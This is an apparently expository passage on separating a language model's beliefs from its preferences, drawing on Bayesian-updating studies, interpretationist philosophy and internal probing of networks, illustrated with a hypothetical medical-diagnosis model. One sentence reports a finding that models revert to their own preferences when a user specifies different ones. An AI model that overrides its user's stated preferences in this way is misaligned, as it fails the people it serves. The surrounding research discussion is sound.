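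Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, study language models as information processing rules and measure how far their updates deviate from Bayes' rule. They compare several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristics often performed better on tasks than exact Bayesian updating, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

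When a model's likelihood ratio is wrong, a coherent update can be less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose a model treats the test result as 20 times as likely in ill patients, when the true figure is 4. Starting from 0.5, exact updating gives a credence of 0.95. A cautious heuristic might give 0.8, which breaks Bayes' rule given the model's own likelihood ratio but is the correct credence. If the model acts on the 0.8, an observer who assumes the model is coherent will attribute a credence of 0.95 to it, and then have to explain its behaviour by a reward gap of 1.61 in favour of No.

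Other studies found mixed results on how well models update. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models from five families, all with pretraining only, and found that larger and more capable ones were more consistent with the theorem. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that models' credences were often less accurate after they saw extra information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in games where they had to infer an opponent's type, a hidden card or a secret identity. Their updates were roughly Bayesian but got worse over long interactions.

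Even a perfect score on such a test can leave the level of credence undetermined, because the games study compares only the change in log-odds with the change the evidence warrants.

### Charity

Interpretationism, a philosophical tradition, uses a stronger constraint, which is that the interpreter should choose the interpretation that makes the agent as rational as possible and its beliefs as reasonable as possible, given its evidence. Donald Davidson, one of its founders, argued that we can't begin to interpret people unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true, starting with simple matters such as whether it is raining.

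In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One of Lewis's principles is that the beliefs and desires must give Karl good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that the observer should take Karl to believe and want roughly what he ought to in his circumstances. This principle allows for errors, and in a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Lewis proposes ascribing to a subject those "we think we would have made" with the same evidence and training.

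Requiring an agent to have good reasons for its actions isn't enough without charity. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner is rewarded for doing whatever it does, so it always has a good reason and never makes a mistake. If we insisted that the medical model was perfectly rational, we'd have to conclude that it was indifferent between Yes and No. Charity lets us reject both accounts because they attribute desires that it would be unreasonable for the agent to have.

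Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats interpretation as a method of prediction. The observer assumes a system is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. A chess player can anticipate a computer's next move this way without having seen its program. Dennett holds that any system we can reliably predict this way has beliefs, whatever it is made of.

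Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to their summary of the view, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

Charity gives different results for the medical model depending on whether we apply it to beliefs or to preferences. Suppose again that only half of the patients with notes like these are ill. If we assume the model's belief is reasonable, we attribute to it a credence of 0.5 and a trained leaning towards Yes. If we instead assume its preferences are faultless, we attribute to it no leaning and a mistaken credence of 0.8.

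Lewis's allowance for understandable errors might favour the second reading. Perhaps the medical texts in the model's training data describe mostly ill patients, because few people write up healthy ones. If so, a sensible reader of those texts would also mistakenly arrive at a credence of 0.8. But this argument depends on what was in the training data. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that, in practice, it's hard to know which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the high-quality text on the internet.

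We also need to decide what the model ought to want. For people, we can point to things like food, safety and company. A language model's purpose could be to predict text, to please its raters or to help the doctor who is using it, and each purpose would make a different preference seem appropriate.

### Does charity build in the answer?

One objection to charity is that the interpreter assumes what they are supposed to discover. They decide that 0.5 is the reasonable credence, treat it as the model's belief and attribute the rest to preference. An interpreter who reads the medical evidence differently gets a different split. This is awkward for an auditor, who is trying to find out whether the model's beliefs and aims are reasonable.

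Wilder replies that he sees no way to avoid some normative standard. He adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so prediction has to rely on a recognisable relation between an agent's beliefs and its actions.

Smolin and Wilder's study shows how much a modest standard can rule out. They note that a hidden number could encode arbitrary behaviour if it could affect each answer in any way. For example, its first 13 binary digits could give the answers to their 13 yes-or-no decisions, which allows 8,192 patterns. Their standard requires a Yes to each decision to become more likely as the belief rises. If a model answered without randomness, each decision could then switch only once, from No to Yes, so at most 14 of those patterns could occur. A standard that excludes so much could easily have failed, so its success in predicting new answers is a good reason to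 use it.

Predictions can also help us choose between charitable readings. We could tell the medical model that, according to the hospital's records, half of the patients with notes like these are ill. If its credence was already 0.5 and it has a leaning toward Yes, its probability of Yes should stay at 0.8. If its credence was 0.8 and it has no leaning, the probability should fall to 0.5, provided it believes the records.

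Researchers can also automate part of the interpretation. In a second study, described in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Yamin's group searched for the preferences that best rationalise a model's stated beliefs and its decisions together. They found that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. Because the method takes stated beliefs as an input, anything that distorts those statements will affect the preferences it recovers.

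Predicting a model's choices can't distinguish between splits that imply the same choices, such as those of the agents with credences of 0.2 and 0.5 and compensating stakes. Taken literally, the definition that Goldstein and Lederman summarise would give the model both credences, since each hypothesis predicts its actions equally well. An interpreter could decide between them by asking how much worse a missed diagnosis ought to be than a false alarm. The first agent treats it as six times as bad and the second as 1.5 times as bad. For a disease that kills quickly, a charitable interpreter might favour the first, but this relies on a judgement about medicine that no further prediction of the model's choices could confirm.

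Lewis and Dennett disagreed about what such ties mean. Lewis held that if the constraints ever allowed two perfect interpretations, this would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett accepted that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same behaviour and that no deeper fact would settle which was right. Lewis's position gives us a reason to look for more evidence about language models, and the obvious place to look is inside the network.

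### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking at a model's internal states because researchers have complete access to them, while the model's behaviour is more limited than a person's and nobody can pay it to report honestly. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that takes some of the network's internal numbers as input, but not the prompt, and predicts whether the network treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling what a probe finds a belief, each of which a model can meet to some degree.

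The first requirement is accuracy: where a model ought to know the answer, its decoded beliefs should mostly be true, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Accuracy on a set of test sentences isn't sufficient, because other properties can coincide with truth on those sentences. A 2023 method by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80% on common facts, but in tests by Levinstein and Herrmann its accuracy fell to 40–60% when the sentences included negations.

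The second standard is coherence, which here covers logical combinations of sentences as well as rewordings. Researchers can test it even where they don't know the truth. They don't know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But coherence is too weak to identify a belief, because many other properties are coherent too, such as what is true in some imaginary world, and a probe could find one of those instead.

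*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence among the probabilities its probes produced. Noisy estimates are bound to fail a test of exact coherence, so it is more useful to ask whether they are approximately coherent. The paper treats its probabilities as estimates of how strongly a model's internal states support a statement, not as readings of a uniquely defined credence.

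Uniformity, the third standard, requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. If it does, researchers can use the method where they don't already know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in a network's internal space that separates true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work by Bürger and colleagues that found two directions, one that works for statements in general and one that depends on whether a sentence contains a negation.

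The fourth standard is use, meaning that the network has to rely on the representation to decide what to output, as an agent relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true, changing its supposed internal representation of truth from true to false (or the reverse), and checking whether its answer changed. If altering the representation systematically makes the answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using it.

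### Separating a belief from a value by intervention

If an intervention on a model changes one answer, that change alone wouldn't show whether the intervention altered a belief or a preference. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. After an intervention that makes "umbrellas help keep people dry" seem false to the model, it recommends a newspaper instead. An intervention that made the model care less about keeping the person dry could have the same effect.

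They also observe that true beliefs would be equally useful to a model whether its goal was to deceive or to tell the truth, though its behaviour would differ. This suggests a sharper test, in which a researcher could give the medical model two instructions, "give the correct diagnosis" and "give the wrong diagnosis". Lowering the model's credence in illness should make Yes less likely under the first instruction and more likely under the second, whereas weakening a trained leaning towards the word Yes should make it less likely under both.

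Friedman and Duede note that few researchers have searched for internal desires the way others have searched for beliefs. Under one definition they discuss, a desire is a state that disposes a system to act in ways that would bring about what it desires if its beliefs were true. This makes the two searches depend on each other, because a researcher needs some idea of what the system believes to recognise a desire by its effects on action.

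### Why a probe needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish beliefs from representations that merely resemble them. Their example is acceptance, a concept from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a statement is to treat it as good enough to act on, even without believing it. A doctor who thinks illness is unlikely might still treat a patient as ill until the test results arrive. Beliefs respond to evidence and not to practical stakes, whereas acceptances vary with the stakes. Both can guide outputs, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, so both could meet the four standards.

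The earlier experiment with two versions of the notes and two sets of stakes illustrates the problem. The table lists the values three internal quantities would have if credence and leaning added up on the log-odds scale.

| Prompt | Credence | Leaning | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence, false alarms costly | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Weak evidence, missed diagnoses costly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong evidence, false alarms costly | 2 | −1 | 1 |
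| Strong evidence, missed diagnoses costly | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The sum behaves like an acceptance because it rises with both the evidence and the harm of a missed diagnosis. A researcher who trained a probe only on prompts where false alarms were very harmful would find that the credence and the sum always differed by 1. The probe could be reading either, and the researcher could tell which only by changing the stakes, not by collecting more patients under the same stakes.

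Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists first studied how these fish respond to signals across the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed them that prey produce narrower signals, and by applying such signals they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Researchers studying language models would similarly observe behaviour across different training, prompts, tools and conversation histories before deciding what an internal state represents. Friedman and Duede add that researchers' own concepts can shape what a probe finds. In studies of networks that play the board game Othello, labelling squares by colour gave very different results from labelling them by whose turn it was.

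This is a strong objection to relying on a probe trained on only one kind of situation. It's weaker against combining probes with experiments, and Friedman and Duede say that research on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing. A researcher could record an internal state that may be a belief while varying the evidence and the stakes, then alter that state and check whether the effects appear in the model's diagnoses, bets and stated probabilities. The researcher would need both the behaviour, to determine what the state does, and the intervention, to show whether the model's answers depend on it.

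### The level of an internal state

Even if researchers found separate parts for credence and leaning, they would still have to fix the constant that divides the log-odds between them. Suppose a researcher identifies a part of the medical model that carries its leaning. Its reading for this patient is 1.5, and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of Yes. To find the credence, the researcher tries to remove the leaning. Setting the reading to zero would lower the probability of Yes from 0.8 to 0.47, while setting it to its average over many prompts, say 0.519, would lower it to 0.6. The two procedures give different credences, and the researcher can't simply choose the first, because a reading of zero needn't mean that the model has no leaning.

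The researcher could fix the level with an anchor, as in the behavioural experiments, by recording the belief-like part when a fair coin decides whether the patient is ill. Internal access also lets the researcher check that anchor. If the reading is the same for a coin toss as for real notes that leave the chances even, both cases probably involve the same credence. Someone who saw only the answers would have to assume this.

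### If there are no separable parts

A network may not contain a separate belief and preference. Suppose developers tune a model under a single, fixed penalty for missed diagnoses. The model needs only one score for each patient, which combines the evidence with the penalty. If its output for a patient is a probability of 0.8, another network could produce the same output by computing a credence of 0.6 and adding a leaning of 0.981 to its log-odds. Those two numbers would describe how the second network works, but no part of the first would correspond to either of them.

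A mentalist, who takes credences to be real internal states, would say that the first network has no true split and that the question "how much of the 0.8 is belief?" has a false premise. An interpretationist could still attribute a credence to the network if that helped to predict its behavior. The attribution would probably fail when somebody changed the penalty, because the network cannot adjust its leaning while keeping its credence. A model that responds sensibly to many combinations of evidence and stakes must keep the two separate to some extent, though it could do so differently for each subject.

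It is also hard to show that a network has no separable parts, since a probe may be applied in the wrong place. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences worked better at later stages of the network's computation, so a search confined to one stage could miss a representation that exists at another. If thorough searches kept failing, Herrmann and Levinstein would consider it much less useful to attribute beliefs to the model, while Friedman and Duede would keep studying its behaviour and largely set aside whether it has beliefs.
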